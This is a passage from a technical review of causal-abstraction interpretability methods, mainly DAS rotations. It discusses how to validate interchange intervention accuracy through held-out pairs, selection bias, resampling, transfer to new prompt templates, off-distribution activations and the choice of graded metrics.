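The gains are large for cities, small for the multiple-choice questions and absent for the carry. Arad and colleagues welcome the gains but warn that a sufficiently expressive map can find features that are not in the model. They ask for more controls to show that the method has isolated something in the network rather than learned the variable itself.

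The warning is right in general, but there are two reasons to doubt that it explains these gains. The carry depends only on the two ones digits, so a map powerful enough to fit variables that aren't in the model should have fit it easily, yet the tanh version gained nothing there. Arad and colleagues also write that the team applied the small network only during training. If the final swap was linear, the proof about arbitrary maps does not cover it, and the gain may come from a better way of training the rotation. Running the same methods on a Llama with random weights would be a more direct test, because a high score for "country" there could not reflect information about cities that Llama learned in training.

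### Does restricting the map to rotations solve the problem?

Sutter and colleagues' result relies on arbitrary maps, but DAS uses a rotation, which cannot store a separate answer for every combination of inputs or compare two objects by itself. If a linear subspace works, the network must therefore have already done most of the computation. They agree that their result does not carry over to linear maps, and the Pythia experiments support this, since the linear scores followed what the model had learned.

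I think the reply is largely correct, but a linear map can still mislead. It can fit arbitrary labels when there are fewer training inputs than dimensions, and it can combine an unused direction with an influential one. It also gained IIA on very wide random networks. Sutter and colleagues found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's task accuracy, which they take as a hint that these maps may also partly learn the task. They lean towards the linear reading of their own results but say they cannot justify it formally.

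Restricting the map to rotations also means that a researcher will miss variables with a curved representation, but allowing any map makes it possible to find whatever the hypothesis requires. The paper's title refers to this dilemma.

Held-out data therefore only partly answers the objection. If the map is linear and the test pairs use new entities, held-out data deals with memorisation, which is probably the main danger. For a more flexible map, the researcher also needs to know what score the same search reaches on a network that has not learned the task. One option is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same number of training pairs and the same test set. However, an untrained copy may overstate how much of the trained network's score could come from the map itself, because training can evidently make activations harder for a map to exploit. The smallest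 Pythia models fail the indirect-object task even after full training, yet non-linear maps did worse on them than on untrained models of the same size.

Another option comes from research on probes, where researchers had the same argument about complexity years earlier. Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe could learn a variable with arbitrary values, and Arora and colleagues later applied the idea to causal interventions. For the carry, this would mean giving every combination of ones digits a random label and training a rotation to move that label. The rotation's score on combinations seen in training would show how much the search can memorise.

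### The best of many runs

Selection can inflate a score even if no rotation has overfitted. Suppose a researcher trains rotations at 100 combinations of layer and token position, and every one of them has a true IIA of 50 percent. With 64 test pairs, the standard error of each score is 6.25 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the researcher can expect a winner with about 66 percent. The expected best score depends on the number of rotations and the number of test pairs:

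| Rotations compared | Best score with 64 pairs | Best score with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 52% |
| 100 | 66% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 55% |

The bias is usually smaller in practice because the candidates' scores tend to rise and fall together. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and researchers tend to score every location on the same pairs. Selection also adds little bias when one candidate is far better than the rest. If one rotation had a true IIA of 90 percent and the other 99 had 50 percent, the best one would be selected almost every time, and its score would be about right. The bias is largest when no candidate encodes the variable.

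We can use this to check the best-layer scores in the shared task. The carry variable in Llama averages 54 percent over layers and reaches 65 percent at the best one. With 1,000 test examples, 32 layers and two token positions, the best of 64 equally good locations would score only about 4 points above the average by luck, so most of the 11-point gap must be a real difference between locations. The result for the position variable is less clear, because its test set has only 50 questions with three pairs each. If the three pairs from a question always succeed or fail together, luck alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 points between the average layer and the best of 32, compared with the actual gap of 14.

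The remedy is to score the winner again on fresh pairs. In the example with 100 locations, the winning rotation got about 42 of 64 pairs right because it happened to fit those pairs. On 64 new pairs it should get about 32 right, matching its true accuracy of 50%. This works only if the researcher settles on one rotation before rescoring. Rescoring the top ten and reporting the best would bring back some of the bias.

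Choosing between repeated runs is a milder case. Both Geiger et al. and Wu et al. report the best of three runs. Wu et al. explain that gradient descent can get stuck, so a poor run may reflect the search more than the network. This is a good reason to keep the best run, but its score should still come from pairs that were not used to choose it. If the same pairs are used for both, the expected bias with three equally good runs is a little under one standard error.

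### Why to resample inputs and not pairs

The standard errors above assume that pairs are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose 1,000 test pairs use 100 different sources, ten times each. If the subspace reads one source wrongly, all ten of its pairs are likely to fail. When the results of two pairs with the same source have a correlation of $\rho$, and each source occurs $m$ times, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

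$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is 2.8. The 1,000 pairs then give only as much precision as about 357 independent pairs, and the standard error at an IIA of 50 percent rises from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Shared bases increase the standard error further.

Resampling the inputs keeps the ten failures from one bad source together, whereas resampling the pairs would treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Each pair's weight is the number of times its base was drawn multiplied by the number of times its source was drawn. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the weighted scores from several thousand resamples.

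Dalton follows the same principle in an experiment that copies whole activations between addition problems. The experiment runs 15 matched pairs of problems in both directions, which gives 30 cases. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 pairs, because both directions of a pair use the same two problems.

### A carry search with separate tuning pairs

Dalton's published search for a carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct used four-digit addition problems in which the base and source have different carries into the tens or hundreds column. A successful swap would change the output in every pair, so a swap with no effect should score about 0 percent.

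Dalton divided the pairs into 1,024 for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for the final evaluation. The search covered four layers and two token positions. For both checkpoints, the selected location was layer 7, just before the model computes the relevant digit. Dalton compared three training runs there on the tuning pairs and froze the best one before scoring it on the 64 evaluation pairs.

| Checkpoint | Tuning IIA | Held-out IIA | 95% interval for held-out IIA |
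|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.1% (8 of 256) | 1.6% (1 of 64) | 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Finished model | 9.4% (24 of 256) | 12.5% (8 of 64) | 6.5% to 23% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which suit small counts better than the usual formula and assume that the pairs are independent. The design handles selection properly because the held-out pairs did not influence any choice. Selection would raise the tuning score above the held-out score, but the finished model scores 3 points higher on the held-out pairs. That difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

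The held-out set is too small to show much more than that the swap usually fails. Eight matches would be consistent with a true IIA anywhere from 7 to 22 percent. Dalton would have needed about 470 independent pairs to estimate a rate of 12.5 percent to within 3 percentage points.

Dalton's account of the search gives no training scores, so it is unclear whether the rotation overfitted, meaning that it did well on the training pairs and badly on new ones. Overfitting is plausible because 1,024 pairs contain at most 2,048 different problems, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the activation. If the training IIA was close to 100 percent, the rotation memorised its pairs. If it was also around 10 percent, the search failed even on the training pairs, despite having ample freedom to fit them. The cause would then more likely be the optimisation or the choice of location, both of which Dalton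 lists as possible explanations, and more training pairs alone would probably not help.

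## Testing the rotation on new templates and output formats

A held-out set can consist entirely of new inputs and still repeat the training prompts almost word for word. In their price task, Wu and colleagues instructed Alpaca to say yes only if an item's price was between two limits, and otherwise no. The prompts differ only in the price and the two limits. A rotation that depends on this wording can do as well on new amounts as on old ones, so its held-out IIA is little evidence of how it would do on other prompts.

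### What a single template keeps constant

Each amount in the price task has one digit before the decimal point and two after it, so the token positions never shift, and position 75 always comes shortly after the amount. The answer words are always "Yes" and "No", and the sentence around the amounts never changes.

A constant sentence also makes it hard to tell what else the subspace contains. If something is the same in every training input, swapping it changes nothing, so the loss does not penalize a rotation for including it. Suppose every training prompt has limits of 3.00 and 8.00 dollars. A subspace that holds both the limits and the result of the comparison could still get a perfect score. It would fail once the base and source had different limits, because the swap would also carry over the source's limits.

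### A subspace tied to the word "Yes"

Suppose the hypothesised variable is whether the amount is above the lower limit. The network may store the result of this comparison and turn it into an answer later. Or it may already have turned the result into a signal that favours the word "Yes", with a similar signal for being below the upper limit, and answer "Yes" only if both are present.

With a base amount of 2.00 and a source amount of 9.00, the expected output is "Yes". Swapping the stored comparison produces this output, but so does swapping the push, a subspace that encodes "raise the logit of Yes". Swapping the push also gives the expected output on every other pair in this template, including the pairs that detect a copied answer, even though the push encodes something much narrower than "the amount exceeds the lower limit".

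A prompt that asks for "True" or "False" can help distinguish a subspace that encodes the comparison from a direction that only favours the word "Yes". For the same two amounts, the expected output after the swap is now "True", and a comparison subspace should still produce it. The base and source will hardly differ along the "Yes" direction, because neither prompt calls for that word, so swapping it does almost nothing and the network still answers "False".

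Exchanging the two words, so that the prompt asks for "No" inside the limits, is a weaker test than it looks if both inputs use the new wording. Being above the lower limit then pushes the source toward "No", which is also the answer the base needs, so a rotation that captured only this push would still pass. It would fail if only the source used the new wording, because the source would push toward "No" when the base needed "Yes".

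Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a subspace with a similarly narrow effect in Qwen2.5-3B. Their prompts gave an object a colour and stated a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. A subspace trained on the colour changed the reported colour on all 240 held-out items but never changed who received the object. A subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and also changed the reported colour 32 percent of the time.

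Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses different subspaces to report a colour and to reason about it. But they intervened at layer 34 of 36, which left few layers in which a new colour could affect the recipient. When they intervened at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3-3B, changing the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49 percent of the time.

### Freezing the rotation and changing the prompt

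The test for template dependence takes a finished rotation and applies it to prompts that played no part in training:

1. Freeze the rotation, subspace size, layer and token position, all chosen on the original prompt. Define the position by its role, such as "the second token after the amount", because an added prefix shifts every token number. Some templates have no equivalent position. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which applies DAS to parallel sentences in several languages, omits one verb position for German and Dutch because their embedded verbs come at the end of the clause.

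2. Change one feature of the prompt at a time, such as the numbers, an irrelevant prefix, the wording or the answer words. If two features change together and IIA falls, either could be responsible. At least some of the changes should come before the swap position, so that the activations there are new. (This is the limitation of RAVEL's Context split for templates that begin with the city.)

3. Check that the network still does the task without a swap. Pythia-2.8b was near chance on the sorting rule above, so Steele and colleagues treat its result as uninterpretable.

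4. Measure the floor again, using a swap with no effect or a random rotation. A small change to the prompt can move it a long way. Suppose the amounts are uniform between 0.00 and 9.99 and the network makes no errors. For the lower-limit variable, a swap with no effect then scores about 59 percent with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, and about 74 percent with limits of 2.51 and 5.51.

5. Score the frozen rotation and compare its IIA with the new task accuracy and the new floor.

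The rescaled IIA introduced earlier makes the last comparison easy. The first row below uses Alpaca's figures, and the other two are invented.

| Prompt | IIA | Task accuracy | Floor | Rescaled IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 94% |
| New wording | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 91% |
| New answer words | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 25% |

IIA falls to 0.70 in both invented cases. The network does worse at the task with the new wording, and the rotation works almost as well as that lower performance allows. With the new answer words, the network does as well as before, but the rotation scores barely higher than a swap with no effect.

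### Alpaca's robustness tests

Wu and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of this kind in 2023. The table gives the highest IIA across all the layers and positions they tried.

| Change to the prompt | High-level model | Best IIA before | Best IIA after | Task accuracy after | Correlation with main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New price limits | Lower limit only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
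| Irrelevant prefixes | Both limits | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" | Both limits | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

For the new limits, they retrained the rotations on prompts that always gave the limits as 5.49 and 8.49, then froze the rotations and changed the limits to 2.51 and 5.51. This is a good test of whether the subspace had only learned to detect amounts above 5.49. Such a subspace would represent 4.00 as too low, although it is well above the new lower limit. With uniformly distributed amounts, it would match the expected output on only about 84 percent of pairs, so a score of 0.95 is strong evidence against this explanation.

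The prefixes were 20 short sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." They shift the later tokens and change the activations without affecting the answer. IIA fell from one point above task accuracy to one point below it, and did the same when "True" and "False" replaced "Yes" and "No". Both losses are small, and the rotations fitted to a LLaMA with random weights scored 0 percent on the same checks.

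Each of these IIAs is the maximum across locations, so the best location may differ between the original and new prompts. A rotation that scored 0.86 on the original prompts could have failed on the new ones, and the 0.83 could have come from another location.

The correlations make this less likely. They compare the whole grid of IIAs with the grid from the main experiment, and a value near 1 means that the same locations score high and low in both. The correlation does not measure the level of the scores, so it would still be 1 if every score moved halfway toward the floor. But the maximum shows that IIA stayed high somewhere, and together with the correlation this suggests that it stayed high in roughly the same locations. Reporting IIA at a single location chosen before the change would have been more direct.

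For "True" and "False", IIA dropped at the last token in the three highest layers tested. Excluding those locations raises the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca combines its working representation with the answer words only near the output. Subspaces there are probably tied to "Yes" and "No", as in the example above, unlike those at earlier locations.

All three variations stay close to the original prompt. None rephrases the question or puts the amount before the limits, and every version still has two possible answers.

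### New sentence types with the same answers

Steele and colleagues made larger changes to the wording. Their prompts give an object one colour in reality and a different colour in another context, such as a painting, a belief or a hypothetical situation. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of context, for example "if things were different, the flower would be white", and applied it unchanged to other types, such as what Alice believes about the flower or what colour it was yesterday.

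They scored the result with a transfer index:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{\text{score on new type} - \text{random floor}}{\text{score on training type} - \text{random floor}}$$

Here the score is the percentage of held-out items on which the swap changes the answer to the source's colour. Swapping a random subspace of the same size, which serves as the baseline, did this on 28 to 38 percent of items. On held-out items of the type used in training, swapping the trained subspace did it every time in all three models.

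| Model | Average transfer index | Lowest and highest of three runs | Answers changed on new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88 and 0.89 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 and 0.78 | 81% to 85% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 79% to 84% |

Steele and colleagues decided beforehand that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, although individual runs of Qwen and Falcon3 fall below it. The results are good evidence that the subspaces do not depend on one sentence frame.

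The answer words, however, were the same four colours throughout, so a subspace that only carried the colour to be named would also transfer from a hypothetical flower to a believed one. This is a particular concern for Qwen, given the late layer and the earlier result on reported colours. Repeating the transfer with materials or sizes as the answers would test for this.

### Frozen rotations in the pronoun-fidelity study

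*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* froze its rotations for a different purpose, to test whether rotations trained for three mechanisms had found three different subspaces. In a typical prompt, a technician uses "they", the next sentence mentions a customer who uses "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. Group binding, which retrieves the pronoun introduced with the occupation, predicts "they". Recency, which repeats the last pronoun, predicts "she". A stereotype about technicians predicts "he".

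In each of three datasets, the source makes two of the mechanisms agree so that the third stands apart. If the rotations are specific, each should do best on the dataset that isolates its own mechanism. These are the average IIAs over six models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters:

| Frozen rotation | Dataset isolating recency | Dataset isolating group binding | Dataset isolating stereotype |
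|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Group binding | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Stereotype | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The recency rotation passes this test, scoring highest on its own dataset in all six models, from 0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.99 in Gemma-2-9B. The group-binding rotation never scores highest on its own dataset, and its average scores are similar to those of the stereotype rotation. The researchers therefore conclude that group binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace.

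Low scores on datasets other than a rotation's own are therefore partly a good sign here, since a rotation for recency should not affect a stereotype. The study also provides little evidence about new wording, because all three datasets come from the same collection of templates and the answers are always "he", "she" or "they".

### Swaps that create unnatural activations

A rotation can also fail on new prompts because the swap produces an activation the network would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose two coordinates of the natural activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only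 a box aligned with the swapped coordinates avoids the problem entirely.

Some of this divergence is harmless because the later layers ignore it. In other cases it can produce the expected output by a route that the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that chooses between classes A, B and C. An intervention meant to change B to A succeeds, but it does so by activating a hidden unit that is silent on all natural inputs. That unit also contributes to class C. The output is A when a number representing the context is below 0.75, but C when it is between 0.75 and 1, where natural inputs never produce C. A researcher who tested only low values would see perfect success. (The intervention in this example adds the average difference between two classes, but DAS swaps can leave the natural range too.)

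Grant and colleagues then tested whether divergence predicts failure on unfamiliar data. They generated vectors with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. One feature had two values and the other had five, giving ten classes that a small network learned to classify. They trained each alignment on eight classes and tested it on a set that included the two held-out ones. Ordinary DAS training reached an IIA of 0.997, so holding out the two classes caused almost no loss of accuracy.

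A harder version used two groups of four classes, one tightly clustered and one widely spaced. Grant and colleagues trained an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the swapped activations would have to move to match the natural ones. Across 30 training runs, divergence on the training data explained 73 percent of the variance in IIA on unfamiliar data ($R^2 = 0.729$). The slope was −0.34, so IIA was 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance.

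They also tried to reduce divergence directly with an auxiliary loss. For each swap, they averaged natural activations that had the variable values the swap should produce, and penalised the swapped activation for differing from that average. With ten classes, training on this loss alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and gave an IIA of 0.999. It also gave higher IIA than ordinary DAS training when the test moved between the dense and sparse groups.

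The experiment with the auxiliary loss is better evidence than the regression. The regression's 30 runs mix three training objectives, which may differ in more than divergence, and a few outlying runs could strongly influence the slope. Neither result comes from language prompts. When Grant and colleagues added the auxiliary loss to Boundless DAS on the price task, small weights on the loss reduced divergence without lowering IIA, but they did not test those rotations on new wording.

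### Overfitting or a different mechanism

Suppose a frozen rotation scores well on its own template and close to the floor on a new one, although the network still does the task. The rotation may have overfitted by finding directions that work only in the original wording, even though the network represents the variable in the same way in both. Or the rotation may be right about the original prompts, and the network may use another mechanism on the new ones. (Dalton's carry search is not a case of either. It failed on the tuning problems too, so there was no success to transfer.)

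If a rotation fails on a new template, a useful first step is to train a new rotation on that template. If the new rotation also fails, the network may not represent the variable linearly at that layer and position, and the researcher should search other locations. If it succeeds, the variable is probably present, but possibly in a different subspace.

To test whether the network uses the same subspace for both templates, the researcher can train one rotation on both, then take the base from one and the source from the other. The high-level model still determines the expected output. If the network uses a shared subspace, inserting a value from the first template into the second should produce that output. If it uses two separate subspaces, a rotation with enough dimensions could include both and score well within each template. But it would fail across templates, because the source's value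 would lie in directions that the network does not use on the base prompt.

| New rotation on the new template | Joint rotation across templates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The original rotation overfitted its template |
| High | Low | The network uses different subspaces |
| Low | Low | The variable is elsewhere, non-linear or absent on the new template |

These are only likely explanations, since the joint rotation can also overfit or fail to train. It should be tested on new inputs, and a third template not used in training would make the test stronger.

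The pairs used for retraining must also distinguish the hypotheses. In the pronoun study, the frozen recency rotation for Gemma scores 0.00 on the dataset that isolates stereotype, while a recency rotation trained on that dataset scores 1.00. In that dataset, the source's most recent pronoun is also the one introduced with the occupation, so the new rotation could succeed by moving either variable. The difference in scores is therefore not clear evidence that the first rotation overfit.

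In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) faced the same choice between explanations. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", leaving a gap where "him" might otherwise stand. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have such gaps. Boguraev and colleagues trained one-dimensional DAS interventions in Pythia models on six of seven constructions and tested them on the seventh. They measured how much each swap shifted the odds toward the source's continuation.

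The interventions generally transferred to the held-out construction, and significantly better than to two control tasks. One control used the same continuations, a full stop or "him", in sentences without this kind of gap. An intervention that only raised the probability of a full stop should have worked on this control too, so the control addresses the same problem as replacing "Yes" with "True".

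Transfer was noticeably weaker for embedded questions, such as the example above, and for relative clauses. Training on six constructions makes overfitting to a single template unlikely, but these two might still use mechanisms of their own. Boguraev and colleagues therefore trained on one construction at a time and tested transfer in both directions between pairs. Interventions trained on embedded questions worked well on several rarer constructions, even though transfer into embedded questions had been weak. Those trained on relative clauses transferred less widely. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop separate mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rarer, linguistically similar ones. The role of frequency is tentative because the study covered only seven constructions, but the results show that two constructions can have something in common even when transfer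 in one direction is weak.

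## Exact-match accuracy compared with graded metrics

Boguraev and colleagues measured how far each swap shifted the odds between two continuations, whereas most of the other studies counted how often the model's answer matched the expected one. The two kinds of score can rank the same two subspaces differently.

IIA scores each pair as either 0 or 1, while a graded metric gives each pair a score that depends on how far the output moved. Geiger and colleagues still call IIA a graded notion of accuracy because its value over a set of pairs can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

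### What the threshold discards

Researchers train the rotation on cross-entropy, which depends on the exact probability of the expected output, but exact match records only whether that output is the most probable one. In a task with two answers, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as 1, while 0.49 and 0.01 both count as 0.

A rotation with a lower loss can also have a lower IIA. Suppose one rotation gives the expected output a probability of 0.60 on each of two pairs, for an average loss of 0.51 and an IIA of 100 percent. Another gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, for an average loss of 0.42 and an IIA of 50 percent. Gradient descent would move toward the second rotation, so a researcher who intends to report IIA should check it on the validation pairs rather than rely on the loss alone.

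### Five graded metrics

In the earlier example, the base is 17+25, the source is 30+47, and the swapped variable is the carry. The expected output $y^{*}$ is 32, and the ordinary answer $y_b$ is 42. After the swap, an answer $y$ has probability $p_R(y)$ and logit $\ell_R(y)$.

The simplest graded score is the probability of the expected output, $p_R(y^{*})$, which runs from 0 to 1. It is easy to interpret, but it compresses differences near 0 and 1. A swap that raises the probability of 32 from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes that output a hundred times more likely but raises the score by less than 0.01. The cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of this probability, has the opposite problem. It has no upper limit, so one pair with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total loss.

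The logit difference compares the expected answer with the base answer:

$$z_R = \ell_R(y^{*}) - \ell_R(y_b) = \log \frac{p_R(y^{*})}{p_R(y_b)}$$

The logit difference between 32 and 42 can be any real number, and a positive value means the network gives 32 a higher probability than 42. Like the lenient matching rule, it leaves out every other answer, so it can be positive even if nearly all the probability went to unrelated tokens. Its scale also varies between networks, so a shift of 3 may be large in one and ordinary in another.

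Normalised recovery deals with the scale by dividing by the shift that a complete success would produce:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{z_R - z_0}{z_{\text{target}} - z_0}$$

Here $z_0$ is the logit difference before the swap, and $z_{\text{target}}$ is the logit difference on an ordinary input whose answer is the expected one, such as 17+15. Recovery is 0 if the swap has no effect, 100 percent if it reaches the target, negative if it moves the output the wrong way, and above 100 percent if it overshoots. A small denominator, $z_{\text{target}} - z_0$, can inflate recovery. If the logit difference is −0.1 before the swap and the target is +0.3, a shift of 2 counts as 500 percent.

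A divergence compares whole output distributions. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{target}} \,\Vert\, p_R) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{target}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}(v)}{p_R(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of both distributions from their midpoint, never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Either one would detect probability that went to unrelated tokens. However, a high-level model of addition predicts an answer, not a distribution, so the researcher has to get the target from somewhere else. The score then also depends on details that the hypothesis is silent about, such as how often the network would begin with a space. (If the target puts all its probability on the expected answer, the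 KL divergence is the same as the cross-entropy loss.)

The last option is the squared error, $(z_R - \hat{z})^2$, where $\hat{z}$ is the logit difference the high-level model predicts. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and has no upper limit. Unlike the raw logit difference, it penalises overshooting as much as falling short. But squaring gives a few large errors a lot of weight, and squared logits are hard to interpret.

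The logit difference and recovery are also uninformative on output-preserving pairs. The expected answer and the base answer are the same token, so the difference is always 0 and recovery is undefined. Mean recovery therefore covers only the output-changing pairs, which makes it comparable to a Cause score without the Iso score. The output-preserving pairs need a separate measure, such as the probability of the unchanged answer.

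### Two pairs in opposite order

Here are two invented output-changing pairs from a task with two answers. In pair A, the swap moves the logit difference from −4 to −0.5, and the target is +4. In pair B, it moves from −0.5 to +0.1, and the target is +5.5. The recoveries are

$$\frac{-0.5-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = \frac{3.5}{8} = 44\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.1-(-0.5)}{5.5-(-0.5)} = \frac{0.6}{6} = 10\%$$

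Pair A has more than four times the recovery, but only pair B is a match. The other metrics divide as follows:

| Metric | Pair A | Pair B | Better pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | B |
| Probability of the expected output | 0.38 | 0.52 | B |
| Logit difference after the swap | −0.5 | +0.1 | B |
| KL divergence from the target | 0.88 | 0.62 | B |
| Change in logit difference | 3.5 | 0.6 | A |
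| Recovery | 44% | 10% | A |
| Squared error from the target | 20.3 | 29.2 | A |

The graded scores also disagree with each other. The probability and the final logit difference measure where the output ended up, as exact match does, and they favour pair B. The change in logit difference and recovery measure how far the output moved. The KL divergence and the squared error both measure distance from the target, but they disagree because the KL divergence compares probabilities. Target logit differences of +4 and +5.5 correspond to nearly equal probabilities, 0.982 and 0.996, so the KL divergence penalises pair B only slightly for having the more distant target.

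Neither pair is a convincing success. If the subspace held the variable, both swaps should have come close to their targets. The match in pair B is particularly weak evidence, because the network already gave the expected answer 38 percent of the time and almost any small disturbance could have produced the match.

Reversals of this kind also occur in practice. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied them in circuits, subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers keep while replacing the signals from everything else. They compared circuits of equal size in pretrained language models on four tasks. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the lower KL divergence on 100 validation prompts also agreed more often with the full network's answers on 100 test prompts. One task used a slightly different accuracy measure. The circuit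 with the lower divergence was less accurate in 13 to 24 percent of comparisons, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

Geng and colleagues note that this happens partly because a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, while a larger change elsewhere may not. With 100 prompts on each side, some reversals between nearly equal circuits must also be due to chance. Geng and colleagues attribute others to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the remaining components. The percentages therefore don't apply to DAS, but they are a good reason not to assume that the best subspace by one kind of score is also the best by the other.

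### When the high-level model predicts a number

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use exact match for every variable except those in the indirect-object task, where the high-level model predicts a logit difference. In the earlier example about Ann and Tom, GPT-2 Small should prefer "Ann", the indirect object, to "Tom", the subject. Earlier research had identified four attention heads that lower the probability of the subject. They carry two signals, one for which name is the subject and one for whether it came first or second. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula to the network's preference for the indirect object:

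$$\hat{z} = 0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,K$$

$P$ is the position signal and $K$ the name signal. Each is +1 normally and −1 if the swap inverts it. This gives the following predictions:

| What the swap inverts | Predicted logit difference | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.82 | Indirect object |
| The name | 1.29 | Indirect object |
| The position | −1.19 | Subject |
| Both | −2.73 | Subject |

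Exact match would be useless for the name variable because inverting that variable should weaken the network's preference without changing the answer. Every pair would then be output-preserving, and a swap with no effect would score perfectly. Squared error can test the prediction because it distinguishes 1.29 from 2.82.

These are the mean squared errors, where lower is better. The full-vector rows swap the entire output of selected heads.

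| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, preprint | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Full vector, preprint | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| DAS, conference version | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Full vector, conference version | 2.26 | 2.67 |

DAS does better than the full vector on both variables, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that the two signals can be separated. The squared errors for position and name are similar, at about 2, which corresponds to a typical miss of 1.4 logits. Inverting the position should move the logit difference by 4.0, so the typical miss is about a third of the intended shift. For the name, the intended shift is only 1.5, and the miss is nearly as large. Some of the error comes from prompts that deviate from the formula even without a swap, which no rotation could fix, but the evidence for the name variable is still much weaker than for position. Dividing each error by the error of a swap with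 no effect would show this difference.

### CausalGym's log odds ratio

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark of 29 tasks on English grammar and scored every method with a graded metric. In a typical task, the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". With $y_s$ for the source's answer, the score for one pair is

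$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p_R(y_s \mid b,s)}{p_R(y_b \mid b,s)}\right)$$

The first fraction comes from the ordinary run and the second from the run with the swap. The score is the change in the logit difference, $z_R - z_0$, with the source's answer as the expected output. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. The benchmark averages the score over about 100 test examples at each location, takes the best location in each layer, and averages over layers.

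A graded score suits these tasks because some of the networks are very small. The smallest has 14 million parameters and averages 62 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Exact match would be hard to interpret for a network that often assigns the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one before any intervention.

Arora and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give" and retrained each method. No network has a grammatical mechanism for choosing between those words, so they subtracted the control score from the original score and called the difference selectivity. The table compares DAS with a linear probe, whose weights can also serve as a direction to swap.

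| Parameters | DAS: log odds ratio | Probe: log odds ratio | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS is about three times as effective as the probe by the raw score, but the probe has higher selectivity in the six largest of the nine networks. Arora and colleagues infer that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the network's outputs during training.

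In the smallest network, swapping one direction with DAS scores 3.94 on average, but swapping the entire activation scores only 1.40. The gap is much wider on one task, where the network has to choose between "ever" and "never" after a sentence that begins with "No" or "The". The network is right 38 percent of the time, and swapping the entire activation shifts the log odds by only 0.10, so the network barely distinguishes the two sentences. DAS shifts the log odds by 5.50, which multiplies the odds by about 245, so its score can't be measuring how strongly the network itself distinguishes them.

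### Why a part can move the output more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a two-dimensional example to explain how swapping one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation that contains it. Suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit along either coordinate. Swapping the whole activation then raises the logit difference by 1.

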